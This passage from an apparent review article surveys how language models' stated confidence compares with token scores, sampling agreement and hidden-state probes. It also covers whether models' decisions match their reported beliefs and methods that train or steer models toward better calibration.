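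Pooling questions from different tasks can also inflate the scores in the table above. Suppose half the questions come from a task where a model is right 50% of the time, and half from one where it is right 10% of the time. A measure that assigns 50% to every answer in the easier task and 10% to every answer in the harder one has a resolution of 0.04 and an AUROC of 0.74, although it cannot distinguish right answers from wrong ones within either task. Much of the 0.032 resolution of stated confidence could have come from such differences between tasks. These differences would raise the resolution of all three measures, so they probably don't explain why sampling agreement did better. Within a single task, the resolution of sampling agreement could be well over twice that of stated confidence.

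Pooling can also make calibration look better, because errors in opposite directions cancel. For example, a measure that always gives 60% confidence has a pooled ECE of zero if the model is right on 80% of easy questions and 40% of hard ones, with equal numbers of each, even though the measure is off by 20 points on both kinds. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) reports pooled and within-dataset ECE for 536 questions from seven datasets. ECE was 0.093 pooled and 0.171 within datasets for a trained add-on that predicts correctness, and 0.181 and 0.251 for agreement among five samples. Some of the increase is due to chance, because each dataset's roughly 77 questions are split into fifteen bins, and small bins inflate ECE.

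### Rankings across languages and models

Terranova and colleagues compared four measures without correcting them first, using models with 1 to 32 billion parameters and 1,000 multiple-choice questions in each of seven languages. Token scores were the best calibrated, followed by agreement among ten samples, verbal hedges, and stated percentages. Sampling agreement was better calibrated than stated confidence, the opposite of what Ghosh and colleagues found. The correction Ghosh and colleagues applied probably accounts for much of the difference, since it removed the overconfidence that usually makes stated confidence score poorly.

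Terranova and colleagues turned hedges into numbers by asking native speakers how confident a model seemed in its answer, judging only by its wording. The speakers gave a lower and an upper probability for each of 560 expressions. Japanese speakers gave lower figures to confident expressions than speakers of the other languages did, so the calibration of a hedge depends partly on who reads it. English had the best calibration overall, though its lead over French was not statistically significant. Instruction tuning generally improved the discrimination of token scores and sampling agreement but worsened their calibration, whereas it improved the calibration of hedges and percentages.

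The order changed when five models answered without seeing the options. On 500 questions per language, the results were:

| Measure | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token score | 0.277 | 0.537 | 0.554 | 0.489 |
| Verbal hedge | 0.251 | 0.490 | 0.564 | 0.405 |

Hedges did better on all three scores, but always stating the average accuracy would have given far better Brier scores, of about 0.20 and 0.19. The two AUROCs are nearly equal and close to chance, so the advantage of hedges came mostly from being less overconfident. The accuracies also differ, which shows that asking for a hedge changed some of the answers. Kim and Kang showed that even when the answers are identical, the text before the answer can determine whether the token score or stated confidence looks better.

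Other comparisons mostly place stated confidence last. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) reports that ECE was 0.29 to 0.58 higher for stated confidence than for token scores in every model tested. In *The First Token Knows* (2026), three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters answered factual questions. A score based on the first token of the answer had an average AUROC of 0.820, compared with 0.793 for sampling agreement and 0.700 for stated confidence. The first-token score also needed only one answer per question.

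*Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports larger gaps between the measures for Gemma 3 4B, with AUROCs of 0.554 for stated confidence, 0.701 for a score based on token probabilities, 0.805 for a probe and 0.999 for ten samples. But the sampling result appears to come from counting how many of the ten answers were correct, which, unlike ordinary sampling agreement, requires the answer key.

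The strongest case for probes comes from Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*. They tested two reasoning models on four sets of 1,000 factual questions, with ten answers to each. A linear probe, trained on whether answers to 10,000 questions from one set were correct, beat stated confidence on ECE, AUROC and Brier score for both models on every set. On a set that the probe had not seen in training, Qwen3-14B was right 27% of the time and had these scores:

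| Measure | ECE | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.529 | 0.812 | 0.455 |
| Probe | 0.014 | 0.913 | 0.097 |

Unlike a constant forecast, stated confidence ranked answers well, as its AUROC shows, but it was so overconfident that its Brier score was more than twice the 0.20 that the constant would have scored. Comparing its ECE with the probe's is somewhat unfair because only the probe was trained on labelled answers. The difference in AUROC is harder to dismiss because rescaling stated confidence would not change the order of the answers. The probe succeeded mostly by distinguishing questions the model could answer from those it could not. Among different answers to the same question, its AUROC was only about 0.65, no better than counting how often each answer appeared.

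The ranking of measures can also depend on the score used to compare them, even within a single study. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compared measures on 50 difficult science questions. Sampling agreement had the highest correlation with correctness (0.31, against 0.21 for stated confidence). But when the researchers gradually removed the least confident answers, stated confidence left fewer errors among the remaining answers than sampling agreement did. With so few questions, chance could explain either difference. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, rescaling six measures changed which one had the lowest ECE, but a linear probe had the lowest Brier score both before and after rescaling.

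### Agents that work in steps

An agent is a model that carries out a task in several steps, for example by searching for information before answering. Lin and colleagues asked agents at every step how likely they were to eventually succeed and how confident they were in the current action. The researchers compared the stated chance of success with the product of the action confidences so far. They also fitted a baseline that used only the number of steps so far. They did not test probes, token scores or sampling agreement.

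A 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model answered 300 questions by searching for articles, with at most six steps per question. Two smaller models attempted household tasks in a simulator, with at most 50 steps per attempt. Qwen3.5-9B made 512 attempts and Llama 3.1 8B made 416. Each cell gives the ECE followed by the AUROC.

| Measure | Qwen2.5, questions | Qwen3.5, household | Llama 3.1, household |
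|---|---|---|---|
| Stated chance of success | 0.125 / 0.591 | 0.209 / 0.533 | 0.650 / 0.293 |
| The same, recalibrated | 0.028 / 0.588 | 0.008 / 0.549 | <0.001 / 0.498 |
| Product of confidences | 0.084 / 0.630 | 0.193 / 0.732 | 0.093 / 0.662 |
| Number of steps so far | 0.046 / 0.562 | 0.021 / 0.755 | 0.009 / 0.768 |

On the questions, the stated chance of success ranked outcomes slightly better than the step count but was less well calibrated, and neither difference was significant after correcting for multiple comparisons. Gemini 3.1 Pro ranked outcomes significantly better than the step count but was much less well calibrated. In the household tasks, the step count was better at ranking outcomes and better calibrated. Failed attempts tended to run until the limit, so a high step count was a sign of failure. The product of confidences benefits from the same pattern because it shrinks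 with every step. But the step count cannot distinguish two attempts that have reached the same step.

The recalibrated figures for Llama are a real example of the constant forecast. Llama's AUROC of 0.293 means that its stated chances of success tended to be higher when it was going to fail. The recalibration method could not reverse the order of the figures, so it replaced them all with nearly the same number. Weighted by steps, the success rate was 0.110, and always forecasting 0.110 gives a Brier score of 0.110 × 0.890 = 0.098, the same as the recalibrated figures. These figures had the lowest ECE of the four measures but could not identify failures.

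Pooling the steps also hid large errors at individual steps. Qwen2.5's confidence was on average 17 points below its success rate at the first step and 32 points above it at the sixth, but its ECE over all steps was only 0.125. All four models were overconfident late in their attempts, when a warning would have been most useful.

*GraphACM* (2026) tested a form of sampling agreement for agents, which compares the actions an agent takes when it reaches similar situations in repeated runs. Across three models and three sets of tasks, this measure predicted success better on average than stated confidence did. But agents sometimes repeated the same wrong decision, as in some online shopping tasks. Repeating a whole task also takes far more computation than repeating a short answer.

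## Do a model's decisions match the confidence it reports?

Researchers can check a model's stated confidence against its decisions as well as against the correctness of its answers. Ramsey's bets infer confidence from decisions, since someone who is 90% sure of an event should accept odds that someone who is 60% sure would refuse. Similarly, if wrong answers are penalized, a model should be more likely to answer when it states 90% confidence than when it states 60%. If its decisions don't fit its stated confidence, at least one of them reflects its uncertainty poorly, but the mismatch alone doesn't show which.

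### Answering and passing

Ghosh and colleagues' answer-or-pass format deducts two points for a wrong answer, so answering has a higher expected score than passing only when confidence is above two-thirds. At 90% confidence, answering scores an average of 3 × 0.9 − 2 = 0.7 points more than passing. Yet the models passed on 26.8% of the 13,121 questions for which they had stated a confidence of 90% or more. If their stated confidence was accurate, they gave up an average of at least 0.7 points on each of these roughly 3,500 questions.

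Passing may have been the better decision even when the models' inflated confidence percentages favored answering. On the 842 questions that allowed a full comparison of measures, the models were right 28% of the time, and at that accuracy each answer loses 1.16 points on average. The models were also small, and may have misapplied the scoring or become cautious because a penalty was mentioned.

Larger models make the opposite mistake. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, gave ten models a similar choice, with one point for a correct answer and none for a pass, but varied the penalty $\lambda$ for a wrong answer from 0.1 to 100 points. With confidence $c$, answering pays when

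$$c - \lambda(1-c) > 0, \qquad \text{or} \qquad c > \frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}$$

A model should answer only when its confidence is above 9% for a penalty of 0.1, 91% for a penalty of 10 and 99% for a penalty of 100. The models answered almost every question whatever the penalty, and their stated confidence hardly changed. Wang and colleagues count both as insensitivity to the penalty, but stated confidence should stay the same, because the penalty doesn't affect the chance of being right.

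The table shows how five of the models scored on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions, with penalties of 10 or more. The scores account for the size of the penalty. The last column shows what each model would have scored if it had answered only when its stated confidence was above the cut-off.

| Model | Average stated confidence | Decisions that fit it | Actual score | Score using the cut-off |
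|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89% | 40% | −0.52 | −0.17 |
| GPT-5-mini | 67% | 26% | −0.54 | −0.09 |
| GPT-5-nano | 51% | 19% | −0.69 | −0.004 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, thinking | 76% | 12% | −0.61 | −0.03 |
| Qwen3-Next, thinking | 94% | 49% | −0.79 | −0.37 |

Applying the cut-off improved the score of all ten models, but this may be simply because they passed more often. A model that passed on every question would have scored zero, which is better than any figure in the last column. Wang and colleagues interpret the improvement as a sign that the models have useful information about their uncertainty and fail to use it. Telling the models to use their confidence when deciding whether to answer made almost no difference.

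### Testing a report when the payoffs are unknown

These experiments assume that a model tries to maximise its points. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, developed two tests that don't require this assumption. They gave models descriptions of patients and asked for the probability of a condition. In a separate context, where the model could not see that report, they asked it to choose between diagnosing the condition, ruling it out and deferring.

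The first test is whether the decision reveals anything about the patient that the stated probability left out. Suppose that a model states 30% for each of 100 patients, diagnoses the condition in 20 of them and rules it out in the other 80. If 12 of the 20 and 18 of the 80 turn out to have it, the stated 30% is perfectly calibrated. But the condition is far more common among the patients the model diagnosed (60%) than among the rest (22.5%), so the decisions drew on information missing from the report. For a model that passes, the decision $A$ and the true condition $\theta$ are independent once the reported probability $p$ is known:

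$$\Pr(A \mid p, \theta) = \Pr(A \mid p)$$

The second test is whether decisions move with the report. With only two possible decisions, a model should become steadily more likely to choose one of them as its stated probability rises. To include deferral, Yamin and colleagues give each decision $a$ a weight $d_a$ for how much better it is when the patient has the condition than when the patient doesn't. If $q_a(p)$ is the share of cases with stated probability $p$ in which the model chooses $a$, the average weight

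$$m(p) = \sum_a q_a(p)\,d_a$$

should never fall as $p$ rises. Nobody knows a model's true weights, so the researchers sort the reports into five groups and search for the weights, between 0 and 1, that make the smallest rise from one group to the next as large as possible. If even the best weights leave a fall somewhere, the model fails.

Failing either test rules out a large class of decision-makers who hold the reported belief, including those who choose somewhat at random. Risk aversion cannot explain a failure of the first test. Passing both tests shows only that some roughly rational decision-maker with that belief could have produced the same data, and a model that misreported its beliefs cleverly enough could pass too. The search for the best weights is also very permissive. A model that diagnosed the condition less often as its stated probability rose would pass the second test,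 because the search could assign it a preference for wrong diagnoses.

Yamin and colleagues tested GPT-5 (with minimal and with high reasoning), DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout on four medical tasks: heart disease, diabetes, fever in children and colic in crying infants. Each task had 200 cases and five repetitions. All 16 combinations of model and task failed the first test. To measure how large the failures were, they predicted each patient's condition from the stated probability alone and then from the probability and the decision together. The table shows how much adding the decision reduced the squared error, and the smallest rise in the second test, both averaged over the four tasks.

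| Model | Reduction in error | Smallest rise |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 6.2% | 0.052 |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 4.9% | 0.063 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 5.1% | 0.112 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 15.2% | 0.074 |

The decision added little for the first three models, and chance could explain the averages for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning and for DeepSeek. Llama's average is high largely because of diabetes, where adding the decision reduced the error by about 30%. Heart disease had the largest average reduction of any task (16%). On the second test, 9 of the 16 combinations clearly passed, and 6 were compatible with no rise between some groups. Only Llama on fever clearly failed, by a small margin.

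A model can fail the first test because its reported confidence is noisy or rounded, even if it isn't withholding information. When Yamin and colleagues repeated the same request, the stated probability typically varied by about ten percentage points. The report and the decision are therefore both noisy measurements of whatever belief the model has, and together they predict the outcome better than the report alone. Rounding has a similar effect, because a model that states 30% for both 27% and 33% could still treat the two cases differently.

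Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, allow for this noise. They requested 16 outputs from each model on each of 500 cases, including probabilities, decisions and bets. They did this in three settings: screening patients for kidney disease, identifying the werewolf in a party game with hidden roles, and forecasting the results of social science experiments. They then tested whether a single hidden number $z$ for each case could account for all the outputs. For a yes-or-no decision $j$, they assumed

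$$\ln\frac{\Pr(\text{yes})}{1-\Pr(\text{yes})} = \alpha_j + \beta_j \ln\frac{z}{1-z}$$

In the most capable models, estimating $z$ from the stated probabilities predicted the decisions well, and estimating $z$ from the decisions also predicted the stated probabilities. The predictions ordered pairs of cases correctly 80 to 95% of the time. Weaker models were much less predictable. Stated probabilities were relatively good measures of $z$, especially in capable models.

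Because each decision has its own fitted $\alpha_j$ and $\beta_j$, this result doesn't show that the models switched from no to yes at the right probability. Smolin and Wilder therefore ran a stricter analysis that set the switching point from the threshold, costs or betting odds in the prompt, allowing only one shift shared by all decisions. Predictions for the strongest models remained accurate, even for kinds of request and settings left out of the fit.

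This seems to conflict with the finding that models ignore penalties, but the type of decision may explain the difference. Smolin and Wilder asked models for decisions about patients, players and experiments, while Wang and colleagues let models withhold their own answers. Wang and colleagues suspect that models have a strong tendency to answer, which would distort decisions about whether to answer but not the decisions Smolin and Wilder asked for.

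### Standing by an answer

Even if a model ignores the stakes, its decisions about its own answers can still follow its stated confidence. In Kumaran's experiment, stated confidence was a better predictor of whether a model would later keep or withhold its answer than of whether the answer was right. AUROC can measure how well confidence predicts this decision, as well as how well it predicts correctness. For the decision, AUROC is the probability that an answer the model kept had higher confidence than one it withheld.

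Kumaran tested four models without reasoning on two sets of questions. When the models chose one of ten verbal labels, the labels predicted the models' decisions better than they predicted correctness, for every model on both question sets. The difference in AUROC ranged from 0.05 to 0.26, with a median of 0.13. Token scores predicted decisions and correctness about equally well, with a median difference of 0.02. They also predicted correctness better than the labels did (AUROC of 0.62 to 0.80, against 0.53 to 0.65).

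Some gap would arise even if stated confidence were a pure estimate of correctness, which is why Kumaran removed from each measure whatever it shared with the other:

| What remained | AUROC for the decision | AUROC for correctness |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence, without its overlap with the token score | 0.64 | 0.49 |
| Token score, without its overlap with stated confidence | 0.63 | 0.69 |

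The comparison relies on the token score capturing nearly all the information that stated confidence carries about correctness. The result of 0.49, which is no better than chance, suggests that it did. In four reasoning models, stated confidence also predicted the decision better than it predicted correctness in 15 of 16 combinations. The evidence for these models is less complete because most of their uncertainty arises before the final answer, which makes the probability of the answer's token a poor baseline.

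Kumaran also trained linear probes on Gemma 4 31B's hidden state just after the answer, where an earlier study of a related model had found stored information about confidence. One probe predicted, with an AUROC of 0.94, whether the model would later keep or withhold the answer, although the model had not yet been asked to choose. A second probe, which predicted whether the answer was correct, reached only 0.66, partly because correctness also depends on facts the model may lack. The AUROC for the decision was only 0.68 at the end of the question, before the answer, so most of the information about the decision appeared once the model had answered.

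### Does confidence cause the decision?

Confidence and decisions could be correlated without one causing the other. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) tested for a causal link in four stages. In the first stage, models answered 1,000 factual questions with four options each, and the researchers recorded the models' token scores and stated confidence. In the second, the models answered the same questions with a fifth option for passing. The prompt warned that some questions might have no correct answer, although every question had one.

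GPT-4o passed on 57% of the questions. The higher its token score in the first stage, the less likely it was to pass, and at a score of about 77% it was equally likely to pass or answer. The token score predicted passing far better than the difficulty of the question did, but it left most of the variation in the decisions unexplained, with a pseudo-R² of 0.11 on a scale where 1 means perfect prediction. In all four models, stated confidence also helped to predict passing after the researchers controlled for the token score.

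In the third stage, the researchers altered Gemma 3 27B's hidden states. They selected 25 questions on which the model had strongly preferred its best answer to passing and 25 on which that preference was slight. They calculated the difference between the two groups' average hidden states, then added multiples of it to the model's hidden states while it answered new questions. A strong shift toward high confidence reduced the share of passes to 7%, while an equally strong shift toward low confidence raised it to 66.5%.

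The intervention clearly changed the decision, but it is less clear that it did so by changing confidence. The researchers had built the direction from the model's preference for answering over passing, so pushing along it might change the decision directly. They estimated that shifts in confidence accounted for 67% of the effect, and that changes in the rule for using confidence accounted for 26%. But their measure of confidence included the probability of the passing option, and Gemma always chose its most likely option, so the measure almost determined whether it passed. The later experiment in Gemma 4 avoids much of this problem because Kumaran built that direction from stated confidence and removed the part it shared with token scores.

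In the final stage, the prompt told the models to answer only if their confidence was above a given threshold, from 0 to 100%. Both the threshold and the token score from the first stage affected how often they declined to answer. This shows that models can follow a cut-off when the prompt states it, whereas Wang and colleagues' models had to infer it from a penalty. Gemma's behaviour depended heavily on the wording. With the original instruction, it declined fewer than 5% of questions until the threshold reached 80%. The researchers tried 20 paraphrases and used the one that made Gemma decline every question at a threshold of 100%, so its result shows how Gemma behaves with a well-chosen prompt.

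### Known odds

None of the tests so far depended on comparing a model's report with a known true probability, although Yamin and colleagues had calculated such probabilities for their patients. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, provide the closest equivalent of the Pittsburgh urns. Their prompts list past cases with yes-or-no outcomes, followed by a question about a new case. In the simplest version, the model only has to count, so if 40 of 50 past cases were positive, the probability is 80%. In harder versions, each case also has up to five features, and the probability depends on how many are present. The researchers asked for the probability in a prompt that announced a quadratic scoring rule. They asked for decisions in separate prompts, with nine different cut-offs.

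They measured the cost of a bad decision by its regret, which is the expected loss from the chosen action minus that from the best one. If $L(a, p^*)$ is the expected loss from action $a$ under the true probability $p^*$, $\hat a$ is the model's action, $a^*$ is the best action and $a^{\hat p}$ is the action that would be best if the reported probability were true, then

$$\underbrace{L(\hat a,p^*)-L(a^*,p^*)}_{\text{total regret}} = \underbrace{L(a^{\hat p},p^*)-L(a^*,p^*)}_{\text{from the report}} + \underbrace{L(\hat a,p^*)-L(a^{\hat p},p^*)}_{\text{from not acting on it}}$$

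Suppose the loss is 0.7 for a needless treatment and 0.3 for a missed illness, and the true probability of illness is 60%. Treating has an expected loss of 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.28, and not treating has an expected loss of 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18. If a model reports 75%, its report implies treatment, which contributes a regret of 0.10. If it then decides not to treat, the last term is −0.10 and the total is zero. The model made the right decision despite its report, perhaps because it based the decision on a different estimate.

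With zero or one feature, GPT-5.5 with medium reasoning and Claude Sonnet 4.6 and two Gemini models with high reasoning had no regret at any cut-off. They reported the probabilities correctly and acted on them. With five features, errors appeared, mostly in the reports. GPT-5.5 without reasoning often failed to act on its own reports even in the simplest versions. When Sun and colleagues gave it the probability and asked only for the decision, it chose the right action 87 to 90% of the time without reasoning and reliably with medium reasoning. At least some of the mismatch without reasoning therefore comes from failing to work out the best action, not from misreporting its belief.

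Sun and colleagues always announced the scoring rule, so their experiment can't show whether the announcement affected the reports. Yamin and colleagues compared an ordinary prompt with one saying that the squared difference between the estimate and the outcome would determine the score. For GPT-5 and DeepSeek, the announcement changed the stated probabilities by 7 to 11 percentage points on average, about as much as they varied when the researchers repeated the ordinary prompt. For Llama, the change was 22 points, compared with 10 when the ordinary prompt was repeated. The researchers didn't report whether the announcement moved Llama's probabilities toward the centre or closer to the truth.

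The small effect on the stronger models is consistent with how people behaved in Pittsburgh, where a verbal description of the payment rule also had little effect. The bias appeared when students saw their chances of winning with each urn, and Yamin and colleagues did not show their models any such information.

Yang and Zhang (2025), in *Failure to Mix*, instead had the model act as the random device. They told models to reply "1" with a given probability and "0" otherwise, and repeated each request 100 times. When the requested probability was 45%, Gemini 2.5 Pro replied "1" only 2% of the time. All eight models almost always gave whichever reply had the higher probability, switching abruptly at 50%. Raising Gemini's temperature to its maximum had essentially no effect.

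The same thing happened when the models worked out the odds themselves. In one task, a fragment of genetic material matched two genes equally well, and earlier fragments had matched gene A 1,000 times and gene B 1,500 times. The five models tested reasoned correctly that they should choose A 40% of the time, then chose B almost every time. Measuring confidence by how often repeated answers agree would give nearly 100% for B, although the models' reasoning implied 60%.

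This fails to follow the instructions, but it would be sensible if each answer were simply right or wrong. Always choosing B would be right 60% of the time, whereas choosing A and B in proportion to their probabilities would be right only 0.6² + 0.4² = 52% of the time. Yang and Zhang suspect that training on questions with one correct answer encourages models to keep choosing the likelier option. *Express Your Doubts* (2025) argues that the probability of a text depends on what the speaker intends as well as what the speaker believes. For example, someone predicting each toss of a coin biased towards heads may say "heads" every time, rather than only as often as it lands heads, as someone reporting the results would.

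Other models are biased in less regular ways. *Flipping Against All Odds* (Xiao, Zenn and colleagues, 2025) tested 101 probabilities with 100 draws each. Llama 3.1 70B was good at judging whether a set of tosses came from a given coin, but when it simulated tosses itself, the frequencies differed from the stated probabilities by 25 percentage points on average. Always giving the likelier result would produce about the same error. The average error fell to 12 points when the prompt gave the probability of both outcomes instead of only one. With 100 draws, chance alone would produce an error of about 3 points. The researchers note that people who imagine tossing a coin show a similar bias when the request mentions only heads or only tails.

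Bigger models don't necessarily do better. *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* (2026) found similar failures in Gemini 3 Pro, and some choices changed when the prompt listed the options in a different order. The gap also appears outside games of chance. In *From Model Choice to Model Belief* (2025), a study of consumer choices, the probabilities a model stated for its choices differed from those implied by the choices it made.

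### How far does the parallel with people hold?

The clearest difference between the Pittsburgh students and a model is payment. The students could win $8, so they had a reason to accept a lower overall chance of winning in return for one that was more even across outcomes. A model can't receive a prize, and an announced score is only more text in its prompt. It might still hedge because it learned from human writing and is imitating people who hedge, but its report would then be biased for a different reason.

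The students and GPT-5.5 are more alike in their difficulty with the calculation. Many students seem to have failed to combine their two chances of winning until a calculator did it for them. Without reasoning, GPT-5.5 made mistakes when turning a known probability into a decision, and reasoning removed most of them.

Researchers can also question a model in a fresh context, without its earlier answers. People remember stating a belief, which is why economists worry that asking for one affects later choices. Yamin and colleagues avoided this problem by asking for the belief and the decision in separate contexts. But Smolin and Wilder found that a model's beliefs can change considerably as it reasons, so two fresh runs may arrive at different beliefs. The report and the decision could then disagree even if each accurately reflected the belief in its own run. Repeated runs also aren't a substitute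 for more subjects, because 1,000 runs of one model only describe that model precisely, whereas the 60 or so students in each Pittsburgh group differed from one another.

Kumaran could read a model's likely decision from its hidden states before asking for it, and could then change the decision by altering a hidden state. The economists had no equivalent method and had to infer beliefs from reports and choices. People's reports and choices can conflict too, as they did in Costa-Gomes and Weizsäcker's games, so a model with this inconsistency is not necessarily less coherent than a person.

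The direction of the error also seems to differ, since models tend to report near the top of the scale while the students drifted toward the centre. But models give inflated figures when they rate their own answers, for which nobody knows the true probability in advance, whereas the students were repeating a number on a screen. When counting outcomes in a list, the nearest equivalent task for models, the best models with reasoning made no costly errors in either direction. A direct comparison would give a model a known prior and vary whether the prompt shows the chance of a prize under each urn. Sun and colleagues used known probabilities but always announced the score, and Yamin and colleagues varied the announcement but showed no payoffs.

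## What reduces the distortion?

Developers can train a model to state confidence that matches a better measure, or they can leave the model unchanged and measure its confidence more carefully. This training can greatly improve the model's calibration, but afterwards, agreement between its stated confidence and the other measure is no longer much evidence that either is accurate.

### Training a model to state a probe's output

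A linear probe often predicts correctness better than stated confidence does, but it needs the model's hidden states, which most users of commercial models can't see. Xi and colleagues therefore used their probe only to prepare training data. A reasoning model answered each trivia question 20 times and stated its confidence each time. The researchers replaced these figures with the probe's scores. In one response, the model had stated 85% confidence in its wrong answer that York was the first British city to be a European City of Culture, and they changed the figure to 66%. They used a second model to filter out responses whose wording no longer fitted the number, such as "definitely true" beside 35%. They then trained the base version of the reasoning model on 10,000 edited responses.

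The trained model states its confidence without a probe. The table shows the results for Qwen3-14B on new trivia questions and the average for three other sets of factual questions not used in training.

| Source of stated confidence | ECE, trivia | ECE, other sets | AUROC, other sets | Brier score, other sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.178 | 0.542 | 0.715 | 0.468 |
| Original figures, rescaled | 0.013 | 0.274 | 0.714 | 0.236 |
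| Training on unedited figures | 0.159 | 0.522 | 0.723 | 0.446 |
| Training on sampling agreement | 0.063 | 0.236 | 0.753 | 0.222 |
| Training on success rates | 0.093 | 0.227 | 0.747 | 0.220 |
| Training on probe scores | 0.024 | 0.113 | 0.783 | 0.147 |

Rescaling the original figures with a curve fitted to trivia questions worked very well on trivia but only halved the calibration error elsewhere. Training on unedited figures changed little, so the improvement came from the new figures, not the extra training. Probe scores were also better training targets than success rates, even though the success rates more accurately estimated how often the model would answer each training question correctly. Xi and colleagues suggest that a model can learn to reproduce the probe's scores because they come from its own hidden states, but would have to memorise any differences in success rate that those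 states don't reflect.

Most of the gain on the other sets came from removing overconfidence. Always stating the model's average accuracy on each set would give a Brier score of about 0.17, not much worse than the trained model's 0.147. This is a demanding comparison, because the trained model did not have access to those averages. It is also unclear whether a probe is the best target. ConfTuner, a method that trains the stated figure directly on correctness, had a slightly higher ECE on the other sets (0.125) but a better AUROC (0.815) and Brier score (0.136). However, in 28% of the ConfTuner responses that also mentioned a confidence figure in the reasoning, the final figure differed from that one by more than 20 points.

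*Making LLMs Say What They Know* (Cacioli, 2026) applies a similar method to eight instruction-tuned models with 7 to 72 billion parameters. Before training, their stated confidence averaged about 95 to 99%, although probes separated right from wrong answers with AUROCs of 0.76 to 0.88 in seven of the eight. After training on the probe's output, stated confidence in the models with up to 32 billion parameters reached 91 to 115% of the probe's discrimination. At 70 billion parameters, Cacioli had to train in two stages and read the probabilities of the confidence tokens instead of the written figure, which closed 66% of the gap. The improvement carried over to two unfamiliar sets of factual questions, with AUROCs of 0.757 and 0.834. Experiments on the hidden state where the model writes its confidence support Cacioli's view that information about correctness was present before training but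 barely reached the stated confidence.

### Training on repeated answers

In an earlier study by Cacioli, *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, Gemma 3 4B answered 2,000 trivia questions ten times each. Cacioli gave each question a target confidence based on how many of the ten answers were correct, not on how many agreed with each other. The targets ranged from 5% for no correct answers to 95% for ten.

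Cacioli's preregistered plan limited training to questions whose most common answer was right, to avoid teaching the model wrong answers. The test failed, with the AUROC of stated confidence falling from 0.554 to 0.509 and accuracy from 57.2% to 49.6%. The restriction had removed nearly all the examples of low confidence, so the model could do well in training by always stating 95%.

Cacioli then trained on all 2,000 questions, and the AUROC rose to 0.774, compared with 0.501 in a control with the targets shuffled among questions. But the model now stated either 5% or 95% for almost every answer. It was right 22% of the time when it stated 5% and 77% when it stated 95%, which implies an ECE of about 0.18. Accuracy fell again, to 49.7%, so the training had changed the answers as well as the stated confidence. On multiple-choice questions from another benchmark, the AUROC rose only from 0.535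 to 0.616. This second attempt was not part of the registered plan and involved one training run on one small model, so it needs replication.

A success rate also hides how a model fails. Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *From Sampling to Cognition*, distinguish a model that gives ten different wrong answers from one that gives the same wrong answer ten times. Their method, CogAlign, adjusts the success rate $a$ in $N = 10$ attempts to produce a target confidence $C$:

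$$C = \begin{cases} \lambda\,(1-u)\left(1-\dfrac{H}{\ln N}\right) & \text{if } a = 0 \\[6pt] a + \lambda\,(1-a)\,\dfrac{H'}{\ln N} & \text{if } a > 0 \end{cases}$$

Here $u$ is the share of replies such as "I don't know", $H$ is the semantic entropy of the wrong answers, and $H'$ is the semantic entropy of the wrong answers and "I don't know" replies together. The constant $\lambda$ is 0.25. If six of ten answers are right and the other four all give the same wrong answer, the target is 60%. If those four all differ, the target is 66%, because no single wrong answer is a strong alternative to the right one. Reinforcement learning then rewards the model for stating a confidence close to the target, with a bonus for a correct answer.

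The formula gives a target of 0% for ten different wrong answers but 25% for ten identical wrong answers. The success rate is zero in both cases, so the target partly measures how consistently the model gives the same answer. That may suit a study of the model's consistency, but it is a drawback for someone deciding whether to trust the answer.

CogAlign lowered the average ECE on the two kinds of question used in training from 0.265 to 0.075 for Llama 3 8B, and from 0.273 to 0.078 for Mistral 7B. Llama's results on four unfamiliar question sets were:

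| Method | Science | Sports | Strategy | Mixed science exam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 0.228 | 0.407 | 0.254 | 0.211 |
| CogAlign | 0.063 | 0.140 | 0.033 | 0.026 |
| Plain success rate as target | 0.060 | 0.213 | 0.054 | 0.029 |
| Rewarding Doubt | 0.129 | 0.075 | 0.087 | 0.090 |

On sports, Llama was better calibrated with *Rewarding Doubt* than with CogAlign, although Li and colleagues write that CogAlign beat every rival method. *Rewarding Doubt* uses a logarithmic rule to score the model's stated confidence against whether the answer is correct, rather than matching it to another measure. For Llama, adjusting for different kinds of failure was little better than using the plain success rate, except on sports.

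A training target that is the same for all answers to a question also can't separate the right answers to that question from the wrong ones. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026), each training question supplied one right and one wrong response, so targets based on the question's success rate had an AUROC of 0.50. The trained model still reached 0.73 on mathematics problems, perhaps by separating easy questions from hard ones.

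### Steering the report

Miao and Ungar change stated confidence without retraining the model. A probe first uses the hidden state at the end of the prompt to predict how often the model will solve a problem. In a separate run, the model rates its confidence without solving the problem, while the researchers add a multiple $\alpha$ of a direction for stated confidence to its hidden states. They had already measured how the average stated figure changes with $\alpha$, so they can choose the value that should make it match the probe's prediction. They average 50 stated figures for each problem. When they added the direction while the model was rating and solving in the same run, its accuracy fell.

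| Model | ECE before | ECE after | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.149 | 0.037 | 4.0 times |
| Mistral 7B | 0.351 | 0.033 | 10.6 times |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.360 | 0.107 | 3.4 times |

Miao and Ungar describe this as a four- to sevenfold improvement, which doesn't match their own figures. All these results come from mathematics problems. A steering direction built from mathematics problems also moved stated confidence on general-knowledge questions, from 4% to 76% in Llama but only from 58% to 69% in Qwen. This doesn't show that the improvement in calibration transfers, because that also requires accurate predictions from the probe. The steering aims to reproduce the probe's output, so a developer who can run this method could also use that output directly. *Calibrating Overconfidence Without Sacrificing Confidence* (2026) instead uses a probe to detect answers that are probably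 both wrong and confident, and adjusts its intervention according to the probe's output.

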